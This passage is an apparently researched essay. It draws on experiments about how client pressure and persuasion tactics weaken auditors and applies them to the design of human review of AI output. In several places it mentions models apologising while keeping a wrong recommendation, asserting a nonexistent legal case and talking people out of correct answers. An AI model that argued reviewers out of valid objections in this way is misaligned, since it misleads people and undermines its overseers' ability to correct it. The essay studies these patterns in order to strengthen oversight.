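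Explicit pressure reduced corrections, but auditors who perceived more pressure proposed larger ones. Both can be true because the researchers controlled what managers said but not how each auditor perceived it. Suppose 100 auditors receive a subtle message. Eighty find it tolerable and propose an average correction of €5 million, while 20 find it excessive and propose an average of €7 million, so the overall average is €5.4 million. Another 100 receive a blunt message. Sixty find it tolerable and propose an average of €4 million, while 40 find it excessive and propose an average of €6 million, so the overall average is €4.8 million. The blunt message lowers the overall average, even though the auditors in each group who find the message excessive propose larger corrections than those who find it tolerable.

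In this invented example, the blunt message works only because most auditors tolerate it. If 80 of the 100 had found it excessive, the average would have been €5.6 million, and the client would have done better with the subtle message.

The real data may also have been closely balanced. A 2015 conference abstract, *Pressures on Audit Partner’s Negotiation Strategy and Decision Making*, seems to describe an earlier version of the same research. It reports that auditors generally resisted explicit pressure but gave way to subtle pressure, whereas the published paper reports that explicit pressure lowered the corrections. The finding on explicit pressure is therefore less secure than the one on affinity, which has the same direction in the earlier working paper.

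We also don't know that feeling pressured made auditors firmer. An auditor who already thinks the accounts are indefensible may find the same message more offensive than a colleague who thinks they are nearly right. Koch and Salterio found a similar link when they reanalysed data from an earlier experiment with American auditors. This makes the link less likely to be a fluke, but the second set of data doesn't show whether the firmness or the feeling of pressure came first.

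More recent work agrees that explicit pressure can weaken auditors. Das, Chong and colleagues, in *The effects of performance-based profit-sharing schemes and client pressure*, tested 95 experienced auditors, most of them managers in the United States, and found that the effect of client pressure depended partly on how the audit firm shared its profits. None of these auditors had a real client to lose, which Das and colleagues take as a sign that the auditors brought habits from their real work. But the auditors may just have reported what they thought a partner in that position would do.

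### A quality check that made things worse

In 2003, Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher tested whether making auditors assess a client's accounting more carefully reduces motivated reasoning. They studied a rule that required auditors to assess the quality of a company's accounting methods as well as decide whether the methods were acceptable. Regulators hoped the rule would make auditors less likely to side with the client.

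The quality assessment had the opposite effect on auditors who were already committed to the client's view. Messier and Schmidt, who summarise the study, say that it encouraged them to justify the method the client preferred. An auditor who wants to accept the method and has to write about its quality will look for good qualities, and finding a few gives the auditor a better case for accepting it.

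This should worry anyone who designs forms for people reviewing AI output. If a form has a box labelled "Explain why this output meets the standard", a reviewer who has just dropped an objection has to produce arguments for dropping it. The reviewer may become more confident as a result, and anyone who reads the form later will see a careful explanation. Asking what evidence answered the objection would probably be safer, because general praise such as "the summary is generally well written" doesn't answer that question the way "the source document confirms the date" does. Kadous and colleagues did not test this suggestion.

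### Which of these causes apply when a model argues

Vague criteria can have the same effect when a model argues for its output, because the effect requires only that the reviewer would like to approve it. A model may even make the problem worse by supplying reasons that an auditor would have to find in memory or in what the client says. If people reject convenient conclusions only when they run out of reasons to accept them, a model that keeps supplying reasons could lead them to accept conclusions they would reject on their own.

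The wish to finish could also act as a directional goal. Defending an objection takes longer than approving the output, so a tired reviewer has a motive to find the model's answer adequate even if nobody applies pressure. This motive is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it because the experiments described here didn't separate it from the others.

Affinity is harder to judge, because people can warm to a model that is polite and has helped them before, but this may not be the kind of trust that Kerler studied. He measured trust in managers' good intentions and honesty, which he distinguished from trust in their competence. Reviewers probably more often trust a model's competence, and that could still make them give way. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, students with feedback gave up correct answers far more often when the advisor had a record of being right.

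To the extent that experienced auditors gave way because they knew more ways to justify it, experienced reviewers of AI output could do the same. A senior doctor reviewing a model's summary knows more exceptions that might excuse an odd recommendation than a junior doctor does, and can use them to justify approving it. But if experienced auditors gave way mainly because partners gain from keeping clients, we can infer little about doctors from their behavior.

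Some auditors became firmer when they felt insulted by excessive pressure from a client, but this reaction is less likely to protect people who review AI output. GPT-4 apologised to the BCG consultants and praised them while it kept its recommendation, and it had no contract to threaten them with. A reviewer may never feel insulted, and may give way to a polite argument without noticing any pressure.

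Only a paying client can threaten to take its business elsewhere, or gain influence by filling a quarter of a partner's time. Even auditors can sometimes ignore such threats. In an interview in Smith Business Insight's *Client Confusion*, Salterio says auditors were more than willing to quit clients between 2003 and 2008, when auditors were scarce and had more work than they could manage.

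## How the way a client argues changes what auditors concede

A finance chief who can't threaten the auditor can still choose how to answer an objection. They can admit a fault, deny it, give up a smaller point or refuse to move. *Persuasion in Auditing* (Brown, 2021) describes a review of 98 articles on persuasion experiments in auditing, and several of these experiments test such choices.

### Admitting a fault or denying it

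Wolfe, Mauldin and Diaz (2009), in *Management Persuasion Tactics*, compared admissions with denials in disputes over internal controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires auditors to give an opinion on these controls. A bad opinion can affect what the company pays to raise capital, and companies that receive one often replace their finance chief within six months. Managers have room to dispute a single failure because it may mean that a control is defective or merely that no control works every time.

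In the experiment, 106 senior-level auditors from a Big Four accounting firm read about a manufacturing company and assessed two control failures, which were either IT security breaches or breakdowns in manual controls. In every case, employees had failed to follow procedures, and the failure could have contributed to an error too large to dismiss as inconsequential. The auditors also read a conversation in which a manager either admitted an inconsequential deficiency or denied any deficiency.

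For the IT breaches, auditors found the explanation more adequate, blamed management less and rated the deficiency as less significant when the manager admitted it than when the manager denied it. For the manual controls, which reply they read made no difference.

The researchers had expected the two kinds of failure to differ. An admission builds trust because the manager accepts responsibility, but it also links the manager to the failure. A denial avoids that link but suggests nothing will change. Perhaps a security breach seems like something that can happen to a well-run company, so admitting it does little harm, while a breakdown in a manual check reflects more directly on the people in charge.

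In the admission, the manager accepted that something had gone wrong but called it inconsequential, though the auditors' task was to judge how serious the failure was. Wolfe and colleagues see the result as a lack of independence, which seems fair, since the failure was the same in both versions. But they compared the two replies only with each other, so the admission may have made auditors too lenient, or the denial may have annoyed them into being too harsh.

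### When auditors notice the tactic

Persuasion can also backfire. Bhattacharjee and Brown (2018), in *The Impact of Management Alumni Affiliation and Persuasion Tactics*, studied client managers who had previously worked for the audit firm. When managers used no persuasion tactic, auditors identified more with these former colleagues than with equally experienced outsiders, so the former colleagues had more influence. A common persuasion tactic made the outsiders more influential but made auditors more sceptical of the former colleagues. The auditors seem to have recognised more easily that the tactic was inappropriate when a former colleague used it.

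Pressure to please the client can have a similar effect. Freeman News' *CFO.com* (2015) describes a study by Sanaz Aghazadeh and Kris Hoang of 85 auditors from large international firms. When auditors felt this pressure, for example because a senior partner told them the client would be filling in a satisfaction survey, they took the client's confidence in its figures as an attempt to persuade them rather than an innocent remark.

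Both studies fit Koch and Salterio's finding that auditors who perceived intense pressure asked for larger corrections. A tactic seems to work less well once the auditor recognises it. Admissions may be harder to recognise as tactics than threats or boasts are, because they sound like agreement.

### Accepting one correction to avoid others

A manager can accept an early correction in the hope that the auditor will be lenient about the rest. Messier, Robertson and Simon (2015), in *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust*, tested this tactic on less experienced auditors, who propose corrections before the final negotiation. When the manager accepted the first potential correction, these auditors trusted the manager more and proposed smaller corrections in total. A partner who later negotiates with the finance chief may then start from a total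 that is already too low.

Ingratiation had much less effect, raising trust only marginally and only when the manager had already given way. The benefit of giving way was also limited, because auditors were no more likely to propose a total small enough for the company to meet analysts' profit forecast. They seem to have understood the importance of that threshold and been lenient only short of it. Auditors aren't always so strict in practice, since Choudhary and colleagues found real waivers that brought companies closer to their forecasts.

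Hatfield, Houston and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Magnitude of Audit Difference and Prior Client Concessions*, found the same pattern in a negotiation over an accounting estimate. Auditors bargained with a computer-simulated client for up to five rounds. They proposed smaller corrections when the client had already given way on another issue, and also when the client's figure was further from their own estimate, so a company might gain by starting with an extreme figure. The researchers think auditors probably don't suspect either influence.

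Both influences affected the final figure only by leading the auditor to lower the opening demand before the bargaining started.

One explanation is reciprocity, the social rule that people should return favours. Hatfield and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small concessions brought much larger ones in return, and the people who made the larger ones didn't feel manipulated. But investors gain nothing from this exchange, so reciprocity can't justify a smaller correction.

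Trust in a manager might justify a concession, but readily accepting a correction is weak evidence of honesty. A manager who does so could be more honest than average, which would be a reason to believe the company's other figures. However, any manager can give up a small point to look honest if they know the tactic.

Auditors may also relax because they have already been strict. In *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting on Auditors’ Acceptance*, Bauer, Bucaro and Estep (2020) found that auditors accepted more aggressive reporting from a client after reporting a material weakness in its internal controls. Bauer and colleagues had predicted this from psychological licensing, the idea that people who have just behaved well feel freer to be lax. Getting a manager to accept the first correction could have a similar effect on an auditor, even if the manager wasn't using it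 as a tactic.

### Refusing to move

Psychological theories differ on whether auditors will resist a contentious client or concede more to it. Ramsay, Bergner and Peffer (2015), in *Concession, Contention, and Accountability in Auditor-Client Negotiations*, found that experienced auditors were more likely to waive material adjustments when the client used contending tactics, which means pushing for its own position. Concessions by the client did not make them more likely to do so.

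The researchers suggest that level-of-aspiration theory may predict this. In that theory, negotiators adjust their hopes to what they think they can get. An auditor might first hope for the full correction of 4 million, hear the finance chief reject it twice, and decide that 1 million would be a good result. The auditor has lowered their estimate of what the finance chief will accept, even though the evidence about the unpaid bills is the same.

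This may not conflict with the experiments in which a client gained by giving way, because those experiments measured the size of the corrections that auditors proposed, while Ramsay and colleagues looked at whether auditors waived material ones. A client's concession may be enough to reduce a correction without persuading an auditor to waive a material one. The auditors in the experiment by Messier and colleagues were also less experienced.

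Koch and Salterio's finding about intense pressure is easier to reconcile, because a finance chief can reject every correction without threatening the auditor's future with the company. Insisting probably works best while it still looks like an ordinary professional disagreement.

### Expecting a strict second partner

Ramsay and colleagues also tested a safeguard that audit firms already had, in which a second partner, called the concurring partner, reviews the audit before the firm issues its opinion. When the researchers made a strict concurring partner review prominent, auditors became less inclined to waive material adjustments for contentious clients.

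The auditors changed their decisions because they expected the second partner's review, so the partner didn't have to find anything. An auditor who expects a lenient finance chief and a strict colleague has an easy choice, but when both are strict, giving way to one only postpones an argument with the other.

Since the experiment concerned material adjustments, it can't show whether the review made auditors more selective or just more stubborn. The reviewer's strictness probably matters too. A second partner known for keeping clients happy could give the auditor another reason to concede, so an organisation that adds a second signature shouldn't assume it will help regardless of who signs.

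### Trading away trivial errors

Auditors can bargain too, by waiving trivial errors in front of the client instead of privately. Sanchez, Agoglia and Hatfield (2007) tested this on chief financial officers and controllers in *The effect of auditors' use of a reciprocity-based strategy on auditor-client negotiations*. When the auditor waived errors openly, these managers were more willing to accept significant corrections that reduced profit, whether objective or subjective, and were more satisfied with the auditor.

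Hatfield and colleagues cite research by Ng and Tan suggesting that auditors don't inflate their proposed adjustments to leave room to come down, perhaps because they consider it unprofessional. Trivial errors are real, so an auditor can list them honestly and then give them up.

Hatfield and colleagues then asked when auditors use the tactic. In their first experiment, 60 audit managers and partners had a list of four significant errors and four trivial ones. When the client was a tough negotiator and was inviting other firms to bid for the next audit, the auditors waived an average of 2.6 trivial errors in front of the client, compared with between 1.1 and 1.2 in the other conditions.

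Versions of this paper differ on whether the tactic improves the accounts. In *The Effect of Client Characteristics on the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors*, Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez (2005) reported only the first experiment and concluded that it didn't, because auditors had required about the same corrections in every condition. But the simulated managers in that experiment agreed to all the significant corrections anyway, so the auditors had nothing important to gain by trading.

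In the version published in 2008, Hatfield and colleagues added a second experiment in which the client did resist, and concluded instead that the tactic can lead to more conservative accounts. This conclusion is the better one to rely on. The figures below come from a 2007 manuscript with the same conclusion.

The second experiment concerned a proposed $2.54 million adjustment to a company's estimated warranty costs. One group of auditors also had three trivial errors, which the partner in charge suggested waiving at the start of the meeting. The other group had only the warranty adjustment. The simulated client first offered $500,000 and then, if the auditor made a counter-offer, proposed splitting the difference. It accepted whatever the auditor asked for next.

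| Average amount | With trivial errors to waive | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment the auditor hoped for | $2.39 million | $1.92 million |
| Minimum the auditor would accept | $1.96 million | $1.32 million |
| First counter-offer | $2.20 million | $1.76 million |
| Second counter-offer | $1.97 million | $1.42 million |

Auditors with something to trade ended up asking for about $550,000 more than those without, though their second counter-offer was still 22% below the original proposal. The warranty figure was an estimate, so we can't say the original amount was right, only that these auditors gave up less of it.

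The tactic changed the auditors' hopes and minimum demands before the client had replied. Auditors who could offer the trivial errors expected less resistance, rating the pressure at about 5.5 out of 10, compared with 8.5 in the other group. After the researchers accounted for perceived pressure, the tactic had no statistically significant effect on what the auditors hoped for or would accept. This suggests that the tactic worked by making auditors less worried about the meeting, although the researchers measured that worry and did not vary it experimentally.

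A computer that always splits the difference also automatically makes a better offer when the auditor asks for more. van Elten (2018), in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*, criticises such simulations because the client follows a fixed script and the two sides have no shared history. In a real negotiation, a finance chief might resent a high demand or recognise the favour as a tactic. Hatfield, Mullis and Trotman (2022), in *Interactive Auditor-Client Negotiations*, later used pairs of real negotiators, but to study how errors add up and whether they raise or lower profit.

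### Telling the client about the technical office

Auditors can also point to support within their own firm. Large audit firms have a national technical office that advises on difficult accounting questions. In *Audit negotiations*, MacTavish (2018) asked 169 finance chiefs and other financial officers to respond to an auditor who wanted an unexpected correction at the end of the year. One group heard that the technical office was involved as a higher authority, much like the auditor's boss. With a second group, the auditor used a coalition tactic, presenting the office as an ally. A third group heard nothing about the office.

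Finance chiefs were more willing to make the correction when the office appeared as a higher authority rather than an ally if the auditor had previously acted as a hands-off "compliance officer", but less willing if the auditor had acted as an expert adviser. Perhaps an adviser who suddenly points to a boss seems to have lost either their expertise or their power to decide. The appeal to authority also made finance chiefs less satisfied with the partner.

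MacTavish warns that the descriptions of the two kinds of auditor may have differed in unintended ways. The experiment also measured what clients would accept, not whether auditors kept to their position. An auditor might find it easier to insist on a correction when the technical office supports the correction, even if mentioning the office annoys the client.

### Similar replies from a model

Models often reply in ways that resemble these tactics. The comparisons below are inferences from experiments in which auditors dealt with managers, not software.

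GPT-4's apology to a consultant, "I apologize for the confusion", resembles the manager's partial admission but admits even less, because the confusion could be the reader's. If reviewers respond as the auditors did to the IT breaches, they will judge an error less serious after such an apology than after a denial, even if the output hasn't changed. The effect may be weaker for reviewers who know that a model's apology is poor evidence that it will do better. A flat denial, such as ChatGPT's assurance that the *Varghese* case existed, could be just as effective for some errors, since admissions had no advantage over denials for manual controls.

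Partial corrections resemble the early correction that a manager accepts. Suppose a reviewer objects to a wrong date, two misquoted figures and a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data. The model corrects the date and the figures and thanks the reviewer, but keeps the conclusion. Because the model has accepted three of the four objections, the reviewer may feel that it is being reasonable and that pressing the last one would be pedantic.

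A reviewer could guard against this by listing all the necessary corrections before asking the model for any of them, because the client's earlier gesture worked by lowering the auditors' opening demand. Marking which corrections are non-negotiable would also help. In the experiment by Messier and colleagues, auditors who had become more lenient overall did not become more lenient about the profit forecast.

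A model that restates its answer at length acts somewhat like a contentious client. A reviewer who has read three long defences of the same conclusion may start to think that a small change in wording is the most they can get. But unlike an auditor, who needs management to change the accounts, a reviewer can often correct the text without the model's agreement, and then has no reason to settle for less. It might also help if the reviewer expects a strict second reviewer to check their work, particularly when they can't simply rewrite the output themselves.

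Letting trivial errors go can't win a reviewer anything from a model. It might still make the reviewer more comfortable insisting on a serious error, since auditors who made this trade with clients became more ambitious before the client had responded. But the auditors' confidence seems to have come from expecting a more cooperative client, and a reviewer has no good reason to expect that of a model. A model can also produce something that looks like a favour, such as tidying a paragraph nobody had complained about, but the reviewer can keep the tidier paragraph and still reject the conclusion.

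## Who appoints, pays and evaluates the reviewer

How long a reviewer defends an objection depends partly on the consequences for them, and much of that is determined by whoever appoints, pays and evaluates them. The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors at a random half of the industrial plants. The change made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limits.

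### How plants bought their own audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because ordinary inspections weren't enforcing the pollution standards. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The regulator could fine or close a plant with high readings.

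The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But plants still chose and paid their auditors. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and hardly looked at them.

The fees suggest that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000.

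### The new rules

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them followed new rules and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this type, so they weren't checking competitors.

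In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, measured by how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and that 73% were just below it, at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. An auditor who invents a reading just under the limit lets the plant pass without making it look suspiciously clean.

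The table shows the results for all pollutants together in the last audit season of 2010, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Share of readings within the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform seems to have made auditors more accurate, not just harsher. They still reported slightly more plants within the limits than the colleges did, whereas auditors who had only become harsher might have reported fewer. The averages could hide errors in both directions, though.

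Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules, readings in the reports under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit. Differences in honesty or skill between firms can't explain this difference.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. (The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The drop came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings influenced the estimate, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

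The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. More accurate reports mattered mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

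### Why we can't tell which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks could pocket a higher fee without doing better work. Repeat measurements give an auditor little reason to be strict if the plant can hire somebody more lenient next year. An auditor assigned at random can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. This reasoning is convincing, but the experiment didn't test it.

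Pay for accuracy started a year later than the other new rules, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules, relative to the other plants. But at the start of that year the researchers also reallocated auditors to plants and showed the auditors how accurate their earlier readings had been. Either change could have contributed to the rise.

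The regulator later adopted part of the reform. Its 2015 guidelines require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which supported the research, says the revised scheme cited the study's findings. If Duflo and colleagues are right about how the parts work together, random assignment will achieve much less unless someone also sets an adequate fee and checks the readings.

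### Assigning and re-checking people who review AI output

In AI review, the closest counterpart to the polluting plant is the team that wants the output approved, not the model. For example, a hospital department that uses a model to draft discharge letters and chooses who reviews them may stop asking for reviewers who object often. A separate office could instead assign reviewers at random from a qualified pool, pay them from its own budget and refuse requests for a different reviewer. This design is untested in AI review.

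The office would also have to give reviewers enough time, which matters in the same way as the auditor's fee. If checking a letter properly takes 12 minutes and the schedule allows seven, even an independent reviewer will have to skip something.

Someone else should then re-check a random sample against the source documents, without reading the model's defence first. The sample should include rejected outputs as well as approved ones, or a reviewer could avoid trouble by rejecting everything. If pay depends on the results, scoring each output separately would be better. The Gujarat formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so a reading that was too low could cancel out one that was too high.

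The Gujarat evidence is less informative about reviewers who change their minds. The auditors there probably weren't talked out of objections, since many seem never to have taken the measurements that would have led to one. Re-checks may have much less effect on a reviewer whom the model has convinced.

For example, suppose dropping an objection saves a reviewer 15 minutes, which they value at $5. The office re-checks one in five dropped objections and cuts the reviewer's pay if it finds that the objection was sound. The reviewer's expected loss from dropping an objection is *rqL*, where *r* is the re-check rate, *q* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the objection is sound, and *L* is the pay cut.

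A worn-down reviewer who is still 90% sure of the objection has a financial reason to keep it if the pay cut is more than about $28. If the model has reduced the reviewer's confidence to 5%, the pay cut would have to be more than $500, which would also discourage reviewers from dropping mistaken objections. So re-checks with modest penalties are better suited to reviewers who still think they are right but want to finish. Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for accuracy, but Claude still talked some of them out of right answers.

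### Sharing profits across the firm or the division

An accounting firm can't easily avoid being paid by its clients, but it can change how much any one client affects a partner's income. Losing a large client could noticeably reduce partners' bonuses if they share the profits of their local office, but sharing the profits of the whole firm spreads the loss over many more people.

Das and colleagues tested this on 95 auditors, who imagined being the partner in charge of auditing an electronics company. The company had set aside $2 million for stock it might not be able to sell, but the audit team thought it should set aside $7 million. The larger figure would reduce the company's profit while it was discussing a merger. Under explicit pressure, the finance chief said the company would probably appoint a new auditor if the audit firm reduced its profit. Under implicit pressure, the auditor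 only had the impression that this might happen.

The auditors then gave the smallest amount they would accept without qualifying their opinion.

| Source of the partner's bonus | Implicit pressure | Explicit pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Local office's profits | $5.02 million | $4.39 million |
| Whole firm's profits | $5.30 million | $5.05 million |

All four groups were willing to give up at least a third of the disputed $5 million. On average, auditors accepted less when the bonus depended on the local office, and less when the pressure was explicit. Both differences were statistically significant in one-sided tests.

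Das and colleagues also conclude that firm-wide profit sharing protects auditors from pressure, but the evidence for this is weak. Explicit pressure lowered the average by $630,000 in the local-office groups and about $245,000 in the firm-wide groups, but the difference between these drops was not significant on the standard test. The researchers then used another test that gave a significant result, but it mostly measured the overall difference between the bonus schemes, so it could have been significant even if pressure had the same effect under both.

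It also isn't clear why firm-wide sharing made auditors firmer, since it doesn't seem to have made them feel less dependent on the client. When the researchers asked the auditors how much their bonus depended on this client, both groups averaged 3.38 on a four-point scale.

The closest equivalent in AI review would be a reviewer whose bonus depends on how much work one product team releases. Tying the bonus to the whole organisation's results might help, but this is untested and the auditing evidence is too weak to rely on.

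Output targets probably matter more. Schaefer and Brazel's *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* summarises a survey in which auditors said time budgets made them less sceptical, while inspections and reviews of their working papers made them more sceptical. In another survey it describes, 40% of auditors said a heavy workload begins to impair their judgement. These are auditors' opinions about their own work, but they fit the idea that reviewers under time pressure give up more easily.

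If a reviewer must finish eight outputs an hour, an objection that takes 20 minutes to resolve uses up the time for more than two other reviews. An organisation could count rejections as completed work and leave time spent on objections out of the target. Reviewers might then take longer over weak objections, so the organisation would have to test whether the change makes them more selective or only slower.

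### When careful work finds nothing

Supervisors can also discourage objections by how they judge results. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) studied how supervisors evaluate auditors who investigate something suspicious. According to Schaefer and Brazel, two of the researchers, supervisors rewarded auditors who found an error and gave significantly lower ratings to those who found an innocent explanation. This "outcome effect" persisted even when the supervisor had approved the extra work in advance.

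The auditor can't know beforehand whether a suspicion is correct, and most aren't. Rating auditors on the result therefore punishes some of them for doing what they should have done.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute part of this interpretation. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the decision to investigate from its result and from the extra time it took. They also found that auditors who discovered an error got higher ratings than those who didn't. But they concluded that supervisors rewarded the discovery and did not penalise the other auditors, either for finding nothing or for going over budget.

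Suppose a supervisor gives an auditor a score of 6 out of 10 for not investigating and 8 for investigating and finding an error, which has a 10% chance of happening. If finding nothing lowers the score to 5, investigating gives an average score of 5.3, so an ambitious auditor does better not to investigate. If finding nothing leaves the score at 6, the average is 6.2, and investigating is worthwhile.

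The disagreement therefore affects what an organisation should do. If supervisors do penalise careful work that finds nothing, the organisation has to remove the penalty. If they don't, auditors may be wrong about what their supervisors want, and correcting that belief could help.

### Rewards that can backfire

Rewarding auditors for reasonable investigations that find nothing looks like an obvious solution. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested it in three experiments. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes the experiments, and an earlier version of their paper, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, gives detailed results for the first.

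In that experiment, 112 auditors with a few years' experience read a scenario in which they had done extra checks on a company's equipment costs. The checks had found no error, annoyed the client and gone over budget. Half read that their manager had rated this work "Exceeded Expectations" and the other half read "Met Expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward.

The auditors then examined the company's sales, which had supposedly grown by 9%. Other figures, such as the number of customers, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version. A larger fall should have made the sales growth look more suspicious.

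Among auditors who hadn't received the reward, 35% wanted more work on the sales figure when the warning sign was minor and 70% when it was severe. Those who had received it responded about the same way to minor and severe warning signs, and only 44% wanted more work when the sign was severe. They still noticed that the figures didn't fit together, but were less willing to act on the problem or tell their manager about it.

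The researchers think the auditors were surprised by the reward, didn't expect to be so lucky again and decided to "quit while they were ahead". Rewarded auditors also expected their manager to rate their next task lower than they would rate it themselves, which fits this explanation.

The evidence that the reward backfired is limited. Averaged over all three warning signs, auditors with and without the reward asked for more work about equally often. The gap between 70% and 44% comes from groups of fewer than 20 people each, so chance could explain it. The researchers also used a statistical model that linked the reward to how highly auditors thought they ranked among their colleagues, and that belief to less scepticism. They didn't vary the belief experimentally, so the model is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be.

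The second experiment gives some support to the explanation. According to NC State, 36 professional auditors again became less likely to act after a reward, but 52 accounting graduate students became more likely to. The reward didn't surprise the students, which suggests that auditors learn at work not to expect one. In the third experiment, 71 accounting students investigated warning signs more when they read that their supervisor consistently supported such work.

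That last result is encouraging, but it comes from students who haven't yet learned what supervisors usually reward. In the first experiment, auditors who had often received such rewards in their real jobs were more motivated to be sceptical, but that experience didn't cancel the negative effect of the new reward. Established reviewers may therefore need time to change their habits under a new policy.

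Their supervisors may need support as well. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also surveyed 127 audit supervisors and found that they gave better ratings to careful work that found nothing when they thought their own bosses would reward them for it.

Training people to be more alert could also have a drawback. Mays Business School's *Spotting problems vs taking action* (2025) describes Emily Blum and Richard Hatfield's proposal that the vigilance that helps auditors notice problems can also make them more aware of the personal risks of speaking up, such as a supervisor's disapproval. An alert reviewer who has found an error in a model's output might likewise be more aware of signs that the manager wants the work finished.

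### Crediting objections when errors are rare

These studies matter more for AI review as models improve. If only one output in 200 contains a serious error, a careful reviewer who checks 100 a week may go several weeks without finding one. For most of that time, a colleague who approves everything will have the same record and will look faster. Even among the auditors in the first rewards experiment, 26% had never found a material misstatement.

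An organisation could instead credit objections that were specific and reasonable given what the reviewer knew at the time. Ideally, whoever awards the credit should not know whether the objection turned out to be sound, because knowing would bring back the outcome effect. They should also judge reviewers on a sample of outputs where no objection was needed, so that reviewers aren't rewarded for inventing objections.

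The auditing experiments suggest giving reviewers credit routinely instead of awarding an occasional prize for the best catch. A reviewer who wins a prize once might decide not to risk their good reputation on the next doubtful case. Neither approach has been tested on people reviewing AI output, and the experiments on auditors concern starting an investigation, not continuing to defend an objection after hearing a reply.

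### Rotating the auditor

Rotation is meant to prevent auditors from becoming too friendly with a client. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must hand over to another partner after five years. The usual argument is that a new partner will take a fresh look at figures the old one had got used to accepting.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz found little support for this argument in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, a study of American public companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audit quality fell, on average, as partners stayed longer. The data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication.

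Rotation did cost audit firms money, because audit hours rose and fees fell after a mandatory change of partner, though both changes reversed over the new partner's term. Firms also prepared for the handover by having the next partner "shadow" the current one. This may explain why rotation did little harm. It could also explain why rotation brought little benefit, since a successor who learns the job from the outgoing partner may adopt the same assumptions.

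Kuang, Li and colleagues, in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, also found no real improvement in audit quality after rotation. They found limited evidence that companies were more likely to have to correct their published accounts later, especially when the audit firm itself hadn't worked for the company long. A new partner may miss errors that someone familiar with the business would have caught.

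These results don't show that long acquaintance is harmless. Partners in these studies normally left after five years, so the data can't show what would happen after 15. When the partner changed, the audit firm stayed and still had an interest in keeping the client. An auditor can also give way on a correction without causing an error large enough to appear in the usual measures of audit quality.

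The results do suggest that familiarity within five years isn't a major cause of bad audits. That fits Joe and colleagues' finding that auditors waived more corrections for long-standing clients without any sign of favouring them. In experiments by Kerler and by Koch and Salterio, trust and affinity made auditors more lenient, but the effect may be real and still too small to appear in overall audit quality. Gujarat's old system also shows that rotation can do little on its own, because auditors had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports.

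The equivalent for AI review would be to move reviewers regularly between models or types of output. This is untested and could easily do harm, because reviewers learn which errors a particular model tends to make. An organisation worried about familiarity could instead leave reviewers where they are and have an outsider re-check some of their work.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

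Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of this specifies who should appoint or pay these people, or how to evaluate them. An organisation could give its reviewers a button that rejects an output and still count every rejection against their targets. These reviewers arguably lack the authority the Act requires, but the Act doesn't say so directly.

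Article 14 also doesn't mention reviewers who notice an error and then back down, so training based on its warning about automation bias could leave out what to do when a model argues back.

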